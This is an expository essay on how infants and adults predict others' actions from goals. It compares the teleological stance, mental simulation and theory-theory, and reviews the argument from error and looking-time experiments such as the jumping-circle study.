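# How Infants and Adults Predict Actions from Goals: The Teleological Stance and Inverse Planning

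## Three ways to predict what someone will do next

Action prediction is the ability to anticipate what another agent will do, often from the agent's goal and the obstacles in the way. Adults do this constantly without noticing, and infants seem to do some of it before their first birthday. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how people do it. Observing that people predict correctly does little to settle the disagreement, because quite different procedures can produce the same correct prediction.

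A man is crossing a kitchen to get to the fridge, and a chair blocks the straight path he usually takes. A woman watching from the doorway expects him to walk round it. She would be surprised if he climbed over it, or left by the back door and came in again through the hall. She could have formed this expectation by reasoning about efficiency: he wants to reach the fridge, and with the direct path blocked, a short curve round the chair takes the least effort. She could also have used mental simulation, imagining herself in his place, using her own decision-making or motor system to choose a route without moving, and attributing that choice to him. Or she could have relied on regularities, expecting him to walk round the chair because she has often seen him and other people walk round furniture.

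The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, compared these methods by asking what each must assume. They start from the fact that a goal alone does not determine an action. A friend who wants to make coffee could begin by designing a new coffee machine or planting a coffee bush in the garden. Nobody expects this, but the goal doesn't rule it out. An action does not determine a goal either. Someone who pours water from a bottle into a cup may be filling the cup, emptying the bottle, cooling the cup or measuring the water. Mathematicians and vision scientists call problems of this form inverse problems. The data allow too many solutions, so picking one requires an extra assumption.

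An observer who relies on regularities assumes that people will pursue the same ends by the same means as before. An observer who simulates the other person assumes that the two of them have similar bodies, preferences and knowledge. An observer who reasons about efficiency assumes that the other person does not waste effort. Each assumption holds often enough to be useful, but they fail in different situations, so experimenters may be able to tell the methods apart.

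### Goals, constraints and efficiency

In this literature, a goal is the end state that an observer takes to be an action's purpose. Being at the fridge is the goal of the man's walk, whether or not he is thinking of the fridge as he walks. Situational constraints are the physical features, such as walls, chairs and distances, that limit which actions can reach the goal. The rationality principle is the assumption that an agent takes the most efficient action toward its goal that the constraints allow.

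The most efficient action is the one that involves the least effort and risk. In the kitchen, that is also the shortest one, but Csibra and Gergely, in *Teleological understanding of actions*, give two reasons not to equate efficiency with shortness. First, a path can only be the shortest path *to* somewhere, so anyone who expects an agent to take it has already assigned a goal. Second, infants appear to consider more than length. They treat a sequence with fewer steps as more efficient, and they do not treat a short route as better if the agent would have to squeeze through a narrow gap. Danger can also make an action less efficient. *Dangerous Ground* (2022), a study of one-year-olds, opens with El Capitan, a 3000-foot granite wall that takes effort to climb with safety gear and effort plus mortal risk without it.

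An observer needs a planner to find the efficient route. A planner is any procedure that takes a goal and constraints and returns an action that serves the goal well. A phone's route finder is a planner, and so is whatever steers the man round the chair. An observer who simulates uses the planner that guides her own movements, while one who reasons about efficiency could use a separate planner, such as a rough geometric calculation unrelated to how she moves her legs.

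Replaying the reasoning is a narrower idea. It means predicting an action by going through the same steps of thought as the agent. The man may drift toward the chair and swerve at the last moment, while the woman in the doorway foresees his whole curved path at once. She predicts it correctly without replaying his reasoning. In AI, the corresponding question is whether a system that predicts agents well must simulate or become an optimizer, which is a system that searches among options for the one that scores best on some objective. A participant in the Alignment Forum discussion *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter* argues that a model of an agent will predict accurately in new situations only if it closely mirrors the process behind the agent's behaviour, which would favour replaying over shortcuts.

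The rationality principle lets an observer infer any one of action, goal and constraints from the other two. If she knows that someone is heading for the fridge and that a chair is in the way, she can predict a curved path around the chair. If she sees the chair and the path but doesn't know the goal, she can infer it by asking which end state would make that path sensible. A path that rounds the chair and then passes the sink and the kettle suggests that the goal is the fridge. And if she knows the goal and sees the curved path, but a counter hides the floor, she can infer that something is probably standing there. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) gives another example of inferring a constraint. People who see someone drive a corkscrew into a bottle assume that the bottle has a cork, because otherwise the action would make no sense as a way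 to get at the wine.

Csibra also tests whether an action is a means to an end by asking whether anyone would expect it when the end did not require it. Pulling a cork is a way to get wine only if there is wine in the bottle, and nobody expects it when all the glasses are already full. By the same test, if a man still walks in a curve after someone has put the chair away, the goal of reaching the fridge no longer explains his path. The best-known infant experiment in the field uses this test by showing a circle that goes on jumping after its obstacle has vanished. Inverse planning models of adult judgment formalise the step from action to goal by inferring which goal would have led a planner to produce the observed actions.

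Simulation can also infer a goal from an action, though with more effort. The observer tries out candidate goals on her own planning system until one produces the action she is watching. Regularities are the weakest method here, because past pairings don't include an action nobody has seen before.

### From animated shapes to the teleological stance

The modern study of these inferences owes a good deal to a film about two and a half minutes long, which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel described in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Heider and Simmel showed it to 34 undergraduate women and told them only to write down what happened. All but one described the actions of animate beings, nearly always people, though two saw birds. The remaining viewer described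 geometric shapes but called the triangle "he" near the end. Nineteen of the women told a connected story, including one about a man whose date arrives with a rival.

The shapes had no faces or limbs, so movement in a setting was evidently enough for viewers to infer goals. Csibra distinguishes two explanations, and the film doesn't show which is right. Viewers may have learned the patterns of human motion over a lifetime and recognised them in the triangles, which would be a case of relying on regularities. Or some movements may lead viewers to infer goals, whatever their experience. Csibra defends the second explanation, which is one reason researchers turned to infants, who have had little time to learn how people move.

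The idea of using rationality to predict behaviour came from philosophy. In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) described the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The predictor works out what the agent ought to believe, given its position and experience, then what it ought to desire, and finally what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. The resulting prediction is often imprecise. In chess, for example, the method seldom identifies a single move, but it narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen.

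Dennett illustrated the power of the intentional stance with a contest between a human and a Martian. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, and the human hears her say that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon pull up with two people and a bottle of wine in it. The Martian, who has unlimited knowledge of physics, makes the same prediction by tracking particles. This requires a vast number of calculations, including the braking that prevents a crash at an intersection. The human can make the prediction without knowing about the intersection. The stance also doesn't depend on how the agent works inside. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), Dennett counts any system that people can predict in this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

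Gergely and Csibra proposed that infants use a simpler version of this strategy, which they called the teleological stance. In this stance, infants use the rationality principle to relate an action to its goal and constraints, without attributing beliefs or desires. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (Gergely and Csibra, 2003) argues that one-year-olds already apply the principle to the world as it is, and that older children also apply it to what people believe and want.

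*The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) compares two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" cites an outcome that comes after the action, while "It wanted to be on the other side" cites a state of mind that comes before it. Both answers support the same predictions as long as the chicken is right about the road. Infants could therefore predict actions well without any notion of a mind. But, as Csibra and Gergely acknowledge, an experiment in which infants expect efficient action cannot by itself show that they lack that notion. Csibra and Gergely also suspect that adults seldom consider beliefs and desires unless they have reason to think that someone has the facts wrong.

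One of the other two methods relies on stored links between actions and their effects, an idea that goes back to William James in 1890. The other, simulation theory, dates in its current form from 1986, when the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published a case for it. They were arguing against theory-theory, the view that people predict others with a body of knowledge about how minds work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the simulationist reply that we don't need to store information about what makes people tick, because "we just do the ticking for them".

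### Four cases that separate the methods

The three methods agree when a familiar person does a familiar thing in a familiar place. A friend who loads coffee into a coffee machine is presumably making coffee, because that is what usually follows, it is what the observer would be doing in her place, and coffee is worth the effort. Most of daily life is like this, so everyday success at prediction is poor evidence for any one account. People may also use all three methods. Csibra and Gergely suggest in their 2007 paper that associations might supply a quick guess for simulation or efficiency reasoning to check, and *The Relation Between Goal‐Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation* (2025) describes recent theories as having given up on a single route to understanding action. Still, the methods make different predictions in four kinds of case.

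Suppose the friend's kitchen has no running water today. Csibra and Gergely point out that filling a coffee machine is most strongly associated with the tap, so an observer relying only on associations would predict a walk to the tap. Simulation and efficiency reasoning can both predict that the friend will use the bottle of mineral water on the table. The case does little to distinguish these two methods, because a human observer simulating the friend would tend to choose the efficient option herself. A learner who generalises over many similar events might also come to expect detours around obstacles of every sort, and *Do Infants Use a Rationality Principle?* presents a neural-network model of infants built on that idea. How strongly the case counts against learning from regularities therefore depends on how different the obstacle is from those the learner has already seen.

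Experiments with adults can directly test whether people expect an agent to repeat its past behavior or take the most efficient action. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) showed 264 people a map on which an agent took the shortest open route between work and home, either twice or eight times. Then a shortcut opened. After two trips, 94% of participants predicted that the agent would take the shortcut, and after eight trips, 86% still did. The drop suggests that people make some allowance for habit, although those who saw eight trips may simply have concluded that the agent liked the old route. The high percentages are more striking because, in a virtual maze used by other researchers, most people who had repeated a route nine times then missed half of the shortcuts available. People seem to expect others to plan more than they actually do.

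Simulation is harder to explain when the actor's body differs from the observer's. If a cat, rather than a man, is crossing the kitchen, the efficient route runs under the chair, but an observer who used her own motor system without adjustment would predict that the cat goes around it. Simulation theorists can reply that observers adjust for such differences. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry already allowed for adjustments where the two parties plainly differ, for instance in skill. But to make these adjustments, the observer has to use what she knows about cats. The more she does so, the less she relies on her own motor system, and the harder it becomes to distinguish her from someone who uses the same knowledge to reason about what is efficient for a cat. The problem is greater with infants, because they attribute goals to boxes, balls and flat animated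 shapes, whose bodies are nothing like theirs.

**An action the observer cannot perform.** Infants of about three months cannot yet reach for and grasp objects. If understanding a reach depends on running one's own reaching system, a reach should mean little to them. Reasoning about efficiency does not require being able to perform the action. Earlier research suggested that infants see no goal in reaching before they can reach, but *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo and colleagues, 2023) challenges that interpretation. Its five experiments with 117 infants tested whether infants assume that a reach has some goal while remaining uncertain which one. Southgate, Johnson and Csibra (2008), in *Infants attribute goals even to biomechanically impossible actions*, found that infants attribute goals even to movements that no human body could make. Csibra and Gergely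 treat this as an informative mistake. They argue that infants who do not yet know how arms bend judge efficiency by cruder measures, such as the length of a path or the number of steps.

**An agent who is mistaken.** Now the kitchen is dark, and the man does not know about the chair. Efficiency reasoning applied to the actual room predicts a detour, but he walks into the chair. The teleological stance fails here, as Csibra and Gergely acknowledged in 1998. Their remedy is to keep the rationality principle and apply it to the room as the man believes it to be, which amounts to adopting the intentional stance. An observer using simulation can pretend to believe that there is no chair. Predicting from regularities gives the correct answer by luck, since he usually walks straight. An inefficient movement can also be a clue to what someone has failed to notice. *Cues to intention bias action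 perception toward the most efficient trajectory* (2019) gives the example of a person who reaches straight for an object despite an obstacle in the way, perhaps because they have not seen it.

Errors of reasoning are harder to predict than errors of fact. A man who knows about the chair but walks into it because he is distracted is not acting efficiently, even given what he believes. Dennett concedes that the intentional stance may give no clear prediction when people are irrational in this way. Simulation seems better able to predict such errors, since the observer's own mind has lapses and biases and could in principle reproduce the man's. Rebecca Saxe (2005) argues in *Against Simulation* that if observers used their own minds as the model, their wrong predictions should fit that model, but the mistakes children and adults make do not. For example, people expect others to be more rational,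 or sometimes more selfish, than they really are. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* replies that simulation can explain these mistakes too, including why they are systematic.

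## Arguments for a rationality principle and for mental simulation

Whether observers' mistakes count against simulation depends on what simulation is, and its defenders describe it in several ways. They agree that the observer feeds the beliefs and aims she thinks the other person has into her own decision-making system as pretend inputs, then attributes the resulting decision to him instead of acting on it. Philosophers call this running the system off-line. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank is standing outside a café, wants a beer, believes he can buy one there and decides to go in. Someone at home can imagine having Frank's desire and belief and reach the same decision in imagination, without acting on it.

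Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman, the philosophers who did most to establish simulation theory, disagree about what else simulation involves. In *Simulating Minds* (2006), Goldman divides the process into three stages. The observer runs the simulation, looks inward to classify the resulting state (as a decision, say, or as disgust), and judges that the other person is in that state. Goldman also helped to link the theory to mirror neurons, cells that fire both when a monkey acts and when it sees the same action. Gordon thinks the inward look is unnecessary. In his account, the observer imagines being the other person, much as an actor becomes a character, rather than imagining herself in his place. To find out whether he believes that the door is open, she asks, within the pretence, whether it is open. Heal holds that philosophers can establish by reflection, without experiments,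 that simulation plays a large role in understanding people.

These differences matter for infants because Goldman's observer must have concepts of mental states and be able to notice her own, while Gordon's observer needs neither. Goldman's requirements are demanding for a six-month-old.

The word "simulation" also covers some things that nobody disputes. Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, describe someone who wants to know how a distorted room will look to another person through a peephole. She can look through the peephole herself. If the dog in the room looks bigger than the man, it will probably look that way to the other person too. She is using her own mind as a model of another, but without pretend inputs, and Stich and Nichols accept that people do this. They doubt the bolder hypothesis that people predict decisions by feeding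 imagined beliefs and desires into their own decision-making system.

### Knowledge about minds and assumptions about efficiency

According to theory-theory, observers predict decisions by applying what they know about minds. They might know, for example, that people usually do what they believe will get them what they want. An observer who knows that a friend wants a newspaper, and that he thinks the corner shop sells it, can infer that he will go there. The observer doesn't need to imagine wanting the paper.

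Stich and Nichols (1995), in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, define theory-theory broadly. The stored knowledge may consist of strict laws or loose rules of thumb. It may be open to consciousness or as hidden as the rules of grammar, and it may be partly innate. A critic who shows that people know no strict psychological laws has therefore refuted only one version of the theory. Theory-theory and simulation are usually compared to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will fly. An engineer can calculate from aerodynamics or test a scale model in a wind tunnel. Theory-theorists think that people do something like the calculation. Simulation theorists think that people use a model they don't have to build, their own mind.

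An observer who takes Dennett's intentional stance or the teleological stance needs less knowledge than most versions of theory-theory require, because they can apply the rationality principle without knowing how minds work. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists this as a separate position from theory-theory, although one could call it a theory with a single principle. The two positions lead an observer to different predictions, because a theory of minds can include the fact that people are forgetful or vain, which the rationality principle alone leaves out.

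Csibra and Gergely argue for the rationality principle by asking what people gain from attributing goals. One benefit is that they can predict an action as it unfolds. An observer who thinks his friend is making coffee expects her to reach for the coffee jar. If she reaches for the box of tea bags, he can revise his guess about her goal or warn her that she has the wrong box. The other benefit is learning. Suppose the friend pours hot coffee from one cup into another, rinses the empty cup in cold water, pours the coffee back and rinses the second cup, over and over. Each step is familiar, but the sequence makes no sense until the observer notices that the coffee is now cool enough to drink. That outcome justifies the effort, so he takes it to be the goal and learns a new way to cool coffee. If she had used an unfamiliar device, he could have learned what it was for.

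Csibra and Gergely think that simulation is well suited to predicting actions, and may have evolved for it, but is poorly suited to learning new actions by observation. When an action is completely new to an observer, she has no experience to draw on. She also has to work out which parts of the action matter. If a friend leans forward and hums while operating a coffee machine, a learner should copy neither. She can rule both out by asking what each part of the action contributes to the goal. This argument shows how efficiency reasoning would be useful, but not that people use it. A simulation theorist could answer that the observer imagines operating the machine without humming and finds that the coffee still comes out. But she would then be relying on her knowledge of coffee machines, and it is hard to see what imagining the action adds.

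### The argument from error

Stich and Nichols were the first to use people's mistakes as evidence against simulation theory. They note that a simulator doesn't need to understand the system she is running. If her decision-making system has a quirk that other people's systems share, the quirk will show up in her predictions even if she has never heard of it. Someone who relies on a theory will miss any quirk that the theory leaves out. Researchers can therefore look for quirks that people have but don't know about, and ask people to predict them.

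One such quirk is that people value an object more once they own it. Stich and Nichols describe an experiment in which Loewenstein and Adler let people examine a mug and asked them to imagine owning it and to name the lowest price at which they would sell it back. Once people were given the mug, they set higher prices than they had predicted, so they had failed to foresee the quirk even in themselves. Ellen Langer reported that people ask more for a lottery ticket they chose than for one they were handed, and observers who watched a buyer on video also failed to predict this difference. The mug is the safer example because other researchers have questioned whether Langer's result replicates.

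Saxe adds that the direction of the mistakes is informative, and compares them with mistakes about physics. When people draw the path of an inner tube that shoots off the end of a spiral waterslide, many draw a curve, as if the tube would keep turning. Someone who used a scale model might also get the answer wrong, through clumsiness, but her errors would fall on both sides of the right answer. Errors that all go the same way suggest a false belief about motion. Saxe argues that errors about people also go in the direction one would expect from observers' beliefs about minds.

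Adults expect people to be more rational than they are. They believe that people mostly weigh the facts and reason logically, and they predict behaviour accordingly. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, for example, an experimenter ordered 40 volunteers to give a learner what they thought were increasingly severe electric shocks, and 26 continued to the strongest. Milgram also described the set-up in detail to fourteen Yale psychology students and asked how many people out of a hundred would go that far. None guessed more than three. The adults who expected an agent to take a newly opened shortcut may have been making a milder form of the same mistake.

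In other cases observers are too cynical. Saxe describes a study by Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich in which husbands and wives separately rated how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and predicted each other's ratings. People took about as much responsibility for bad events as for good ones, but expected their spouses to claim more of the good and less of the bad. Students who had never met the couples expected an even stronger bias.

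Her third case comes from a 1996 experiment by Ruffman. A four-year-old and an adult sit in front of two dishes. The round dish holds red and green beads, and the square one holds only yellow beads. Both watch as a bead from the round dish goes into a bag under cover, but only the child knows that it is green. When an experimenter asks what colour the adult thinks it is, the best answer is that she doesn't know, or that she thinks it is red or green. Most children answer red. None picks yellow, so they are not guessing at random. If the children had simulated the adult's thinking and mistakenly included their own knowledge, they would have answered green. Saxe concludes that four-year-olds hold a false theory that anyone who doesn't know a fact must be wrong about it.

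The most common defence of simulation when an observer predicts wrongly is that the observer's decision-making system worked properly but received the wrong pretend inputs. The psychologist Paul Harris made this reply about an experiment on stubborn beliefs. Experimenters told people that they were unusually good, or unusually bad, at a task, and later revealed that the test was a sham. Many went on believing the result. When Stich and Nichols described the experiment to students, most failed to predict this. Harris pointed out that the students had heard about the false result and the correction together, so they never had a chance to settle into the false belief.

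Stich and Nichols separated the two pieces of information by about an hour. Most of the students still got it wrong, but the test had only a handful of students and no proper controls. Stich and Nichols also cite a stronger test by Bierbrauer, in which observers watched a word-for-word re-enactment of a Milgram session where the volunteer gave the maximum shock. The observers still greatly underestimated how many others would obey, even when they had played the volunteer's part themselves. Pretend inputs always differ from real ones in some way, so a defender of simulation can always attribute a wrong prediction to some difference. Stich and Nichols object that this defense makes the theory untestable. The defense also makes it puzzling that people's predictions are usually right.

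Saxe accepts that wrong inputs explain one class of mistakes. Both children and adults tend to assume that others know what they know. Simulation theory predicts this, because a simulator needs effort to hold back her own beliefs. But Saxe thinks that a defender of simulation who blames wrong inputs for the other mistakes must explain why the inputs were wrong in just that way. The observer might use a theory about minds to choose her pretend inputs. Saxe allows that this mixed account would fit all the errors, but it lacks the simplicity that made simulation attractive.

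By 1997 the philosophers Stich and Nichols had weakened their own argument. They now agreed with Heal that an observer's beliefs can interfere with a simulation. If a well-informed friend says that someone will accept a job, the observer may trust the friend and disregard her own simulation. A wrong prediction therefore doesn't prove that no simulation took place. But neither they nor Heal thought that such interference explained the results with mugs and lottery tickets.

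Heal explained those results by arguing that an observer can simulate only the rational steps in another person's thinking. Owning a mug doesn't make it better, so on her view simulation cannot reproduce the owner's reluctance to part with it. Stich and Nichols reply that her notion of rationality is loose enough to fit whatever people predict correctly. They cite a story about two travellers who share a limousine to the airport and arrive half an hour after their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane's flight left on time, while Mr Tees's was late and left five minutes ago. When asked who is more upset, 96% of people say Mr Tees. They are presumably right, but his extra distress seems no more rational than the mug owner's attachment.

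Stich and Nichols propose dropping rationality from Heal's account and keeping the rest. On this version, only some mental mechanisms can run on pretend inputs, and only experiments can show which ones. This makes simulation theory more plausible, but it weakens the argument from error. When people fail to predict a quirk, a theory-theorist will say that their theory is incomplete, and a simulation theorist will say that the quirk comes from a mechanism that can't run on pretend inputs. In a later book, Nichols and Stich went further and suggested that accurate predictions probably come from simulation and inaccurate ones from something else. Saxe disagrees, because people keep rules of thumb that usually work, so a correct prediction may come from a theory too.

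Timothy Short and Kevin Riggs, in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, accept that the mistakes are systematic. To explain the pattern, they suggest that observers leave other people's biases out of the simulation because they are not in the situation that triggers those biases. Milgram's students were calm, while his volunteers were taking orders from an authority, and fourteen of the forty volunteers laughed or smiled nervously and three had uncontrollable seizures. A second reason is that observers often reason slowly and carefully about someone who is reacting quickly. In both cases, the simulated person is more rational than the real one, which is the mistake that Saxe describes.

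This explanation works less well for the married couples. Short and Riggs point out that Saxe simplified the data. Husbands and wives claimed too much responsibility for bad events as well as good ones, probably because people remember their own actions more easily than anyone else's. Short and Riggs say that the observers failed to simulate this effect of memory. But leaving it out should have led observers to expect roughly fair claims about everything, and instead they expected people to claim too much responsibility for good events and too little for bad ones. Kruger and Gilovich also asked the students to explain their predictions, and 83% appealed at least once to people's wish to look good. People do invent reasons afterwards, but the belief these students stated fits the mistake they made, as Saxe's argument requires.

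Short and Riggs's account of the bead experiment is more successful. To simulate the adult's ignorance, the child has to ignore the fact that the bead is green. If she is still suppressing "green" when she answers, the only colour left from the round dish is red. This explains the error without attributing a false theory of ignorance to her. The two explanations would predict the same answer in many variations of the task, but Saxe's implies that children improve by correcting their theory, while Short and Riggs's implies that they improve by gaining better control over what they suppress.

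The finding that people expect too much rationality from others fits the rationality principle well, since an observer who assumes rational action will be surprised whenever people fall short. But someone who simulates others while calm and leaves out their biases will make the same mistake, so the finding does not favor either account. Excessive cynicism is harder for both accounts to explain, and it suggests that adults also have specific beliefs about what people are like. Most of these experiments also concern judgments, prices and obedience rather than simple actions like walking around a chair, where there may be no bias for an observer to miss.

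### Running one's own planner for someone else

Suppose the woman in the kitchen doorway predicts the man's route to the fridge with the same planner that guides her own walking. She is applying the rationality principle, because she expects him to take the most efficient route. She is also using her own decision-making process to predict his actions, which counts as simulation under some definitions but not others.

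Goldman defines simulation mainly by resemblance. One mental state simulates another if it resembles the other in important respects and if this resemblance is part of its function. Goldman adds the second condition because resemblance is mutual. If Lisa sees a banana and a friend pictures one, the friend may be simulating Lisa's experience, but Lisa is not simulating the friend's mental image.

The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that Goldman's definition is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Rosanna, an imaginary super-reasoner who forms an image of the banana by reasoning from her detailed knowledge of human vision. Her image resembles Lisa's experience, as it is meant to, so it is a simulation by Goldman's definition. Yet she produced it in exactly the way that theory-theorists describe. If resemblance is enough, a good enough theorist counts as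 a simulator, and simulation theory and theory-theory no longer disagree.

Hurley preferred to define simulation by reuse. On this definition, one state simulates another if the same type of mechanism produces both, doing its primary job in one case and a secondary job in the other. Lisa uses her visual system to see the banana, and her friend reuses his to picture it. Rosanna uses her powers of reasoning, so she is not simulating. Goldman answered that reuse isn't enough either. Someone who pictures the Golden Gate Bridge is reusing his visual system, but he is not simulating Lisa's view of a banana. The encyclopedia entry defines simulation as requiring both reuse and resemblance.

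The woman in the doorway is simulating by the reuse definition, because her planner's primary job is to guide her own movements and she is now running it on the man's position and goal while she stands still. The route she arrives at also resembles the one he chooses, so she meets the combined definition as well. But she can meet both definitions without replaying his reasoning, because they compare the mechanisms and the resulting states and leave open what happens in between. He may think of moving the chair, remember that it is heavy, and only then decide to walk round it. She may plan backwards from the fridge and never consider moving the chair.

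The woman in the doorway may be simulating even if the man didn't reason at all. Suppose he walks round the chair out of habit, because it has stood there for years. Strictly speaking, her imagined route doesn't simulate his choice, because no planner produced that choice this time. But the encyclopedia defines a simulation process more loosely. The output need only resemble some state that the mechanism produced, at some time and in some person, while doing its primary job. By that standard, she is running a simulation process. The encyclopedia accepts an odd consequence of this definition. If Napoleon pictured a red apple in 1815, he was simulating the sight of a red apple by a woman born about 150 years after his death.

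The rationality principle and the reuse definition also concern different levels of explanation. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes from the procedure it follows and the physical machinery that carries it out. The rationality principle describes what the observer computes, namely the most efficient action for a given goal and constraints, while the reuse definition concerns the machinery. An observer could satisfy the principle with the planner she uses for her own actions, a separate planner for other people's actions, or a rough geometric rule. An experiment that shows only that people expect efficient action cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Nor can testing a computational model of adult judgment only on the judgments it predicts, even if the model includes a noisy planner that sometimes picks a worse option.

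Goldman supports simulation theory with the example of a group of friends who haven't yet decided where to eat. The driver plots a route to restaurant A in case they choose it. Goldman thinks the driver pretends to have the goal of going there and runs his decision-making system off-line. If so, everyone must accept that people have off-line machinery, and simulation theory needs to add very little to explain how they predict others. Stich and Nichols reply that the driver may just be working out the best way to get to the restaurant, as an engineer works out the best way to build a bridge at a given site without pretending to want anything.

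The woman in the doorway could be like the engineer. The question "What is the best way from here to the fridge?" is about the kitchen. If a planner's primary job includes finding routes to places that nobody has decided to go to, then she is using her planner in the ordinary way, and by the reuse definition she is not simulating. Whether she is simulating therefore depends on how one describes the planner's job, and philosophers who agreed on every fact about what happens in her head could still disagree about that description.

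Heal raised a related difficulty with a hypothetical case in which people have two decision-making mechanisms that follow the same rules, one for real beliefs and desires and the other for imagined ones. Someone who predicts Frank's decision with the second mechanism is not reusing the first, so by the reuse definition she is not simulating, even though her prediction would be the same either way. Heal concludes that a definition of simulation should not mention mechanisms. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft reply that a single mechanism is the simpler hypothesis. They add that people's real beliefs affect the decisions they reach in imagination, which would be hard to explain if the two mechanisms worked in isolation.

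Evidence from brain injury could help with the factual part of the dispute. Stich and Nichols suggest looking for people who can no longer make sensible decisions of their own but still predict other people's decisions normally. Such cases would count against the view that a single mechanism is responsible for both abilities. If the two abilities always failed together, and in similar ways, that would favour simulation.

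### Whether the two theories collapse into one

Dennett suspected that simulation was a form of theory. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on what he knows about bridges, and he asked why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be any different. Heal and Goldman replied that other people, unlike bridges, have minds like his, so he can work out what follows from their beliefs by reasoning from those beliefs himself. Frank Jackson objected that this works only if the person simulating assumes that other people's minds resemble their own, and that this assumption is itself a piece of theory. A simulation theorist can answer that the resemblance has to exist but nobody has to believe in it, just as salt dissolves because of its molecular structure whether or not anyone knows about that structure.

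The distinction between the two theories may also fail for a different reason. *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (Heal, 1994) starts from the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it. According to Davies, someone tacitly knows a theory if, for each of its propositions, she has a separate internal element that leads her from premises to conclusions as the proposition would. Heal then imagines a person who carries a spare heart. To predict how fast a friend's heart will beat after three flights of stairs, he gives the spare heart suitable inputs and observes the result. The heart's size, layout and muscle strength each affect a range of his predictions, as the separate axioms of a theory would. By Davies's account, he therefore has a tacit theory of hearts. By the same reasoning, someone who uses her own mind to predict other people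 has a tacit theory of minds, and someone who runs her own planner to predict their actions has a tacit theory of efficient action.

Stich and Nichols avoid the collapse by stipulating that a theory must lie outside the system that makes the observer's own decisions. Under this stipulation, a spare mind would count as a theory but the observer's own mind would not. Heal grants that this restores a difference, but she doubts that the difference matters to any important philosophical question.

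Heal prefers to ask how people's abilities depend on one another. Theory-theorists treat thinking about interest rates and thinking about someone's thoughts about interest rates as separate skills, each with its own body of knowledge. Heal thinks the second skill is an extension of the first. Anyone who wants to know what a banker will conclude from a rise in rates has to think about rates and follow the implications much as the banker would. A theory of minds may include the principle that beliefs and desires lead to actions, but nobody can use it to work out what these particular beliefs lead to unless it also includes an account of which facts are relevant to which conclusions. Researchers have found it extremely difficult to write down such an account, and theory-theorists have to suppose that small children already know one tacitly. Heal argues that some simulation, in the sense of thinking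 through the same subject matter as the other person, is therefore unavoidable.

Heal proposes this without claiming to have proved it. A theory-theorist can make the task easier by letting observers assume that other people share their beliefs unless there is reason to think otherwise. Stich and Nichols describe how someone might use this assumption to predict who a colleague would expect to become president if Bill Clinton died. But they add that relying on one's own beliefs in this way is simulation in the broad sense.

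Heal's argument applies only to predictions that involve thinking about someone's thoughts. An infant who takes the teleological stance thinks about the fridge, the chair and the path between them, but attributes no thoughts to the man, so the argument gives no reason to think the infant is simulating him. The argument does apply when the kitchen is dark and the woman in the doorway knows that the man hasn't noticed the chair. She then has to consider what he believes, and on Heal's view she does this by thinking about the kitchen as if the chair weren't there.

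## Looking-time experiments on whether infants expect efficient action

A six-month-old infant watching the man in the kitchen cannot say which way she expects him to walk, and she does little besides look that would reveal it. Most of the evidence that infants expect efficient action therefore comes from timing how long they watch short films. This method, called violation of expectation, works because infants usually watch longer when something surprises them or is hard to make sense of, as Mascaro and Csibra (2022) explain in *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions*.

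### Inferring an expectation from looking time

An experiment usually begins with habituation, in which the infant watches the same kind of event repeatedly until she loses interest. Liu and Spelke (2017) followed typical rules in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*. They ended a trial when the infant looked away for two seconds or had watched for a total of one minute. Once her looking time over the latest three trials fell below half her looking time over the first three, they showed her two test films in alternation. Parents held the infants on their laps and kept their own eyes closed, and the researcher who timed the looks did not know which film was playing.

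Infants also look longer at things that are new to them, so if the unexpected film were also the newer one, novelty alone could explain a longer look. Researchers therefore make the expected film the newer one. It shows a movement the infant has never seen, while the unexpected film repeats the movement she has just watched until she lost interest. An infant who responds only to novelty should look longer at the expected film.

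A jump is livelier than a slide, so infants might find it more fun to watch regardless of what they expect. To check for this, researchers show the same two test films to other infants after a different habituation film that gives them no reason to expect either movement.

### The circle that jumps over a barrier

Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) used this design in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. They thought that earlier evidence that infants understand intentions, such as their use of gestures to get things, had simpler explanations. They argued that a better test was whether infants could work out what a rational agent would do in a situation where they had not yet seen it act.

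Twelve-month-olds watched an animation until they habituated to it. In the animation, a small circle jumped over a rectangular block to reach a large circle and touch it. The infants then saw two test films without the block. In one, the small circle made the same jump, and in the other it went straight to the large circle. In *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, a keynote address to a robotics conference, Gergely reports that the infants looked significantly longer at the jump. The straight path did not revive their interest, even though it was new to them.

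For the control group, the block stood behind the small circle, where it did not obstruct the circle's path, but the circle jumped anyway. These infants then saw the same two test films and looked equally long at both. The jump was therefore not more interesting in itself, and held infants' attention longer only if they had earlier seen the circle jump over an obstacle that was now gone. According to Gergely, the control infants could not make sense of the jump as a way of reaching the large circle, because the straight path had always been open, so they had no basis for predicting what the small circle would do next.

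The 1995 paper concluded that one-year-olds take Dennett's intentional stance. Two years later, Gergely and Csibra described the same infants as taking a teleological stance, which does not yet involve attributing mental states. No new data required this change, because both interpretations predict the same path for the circle.

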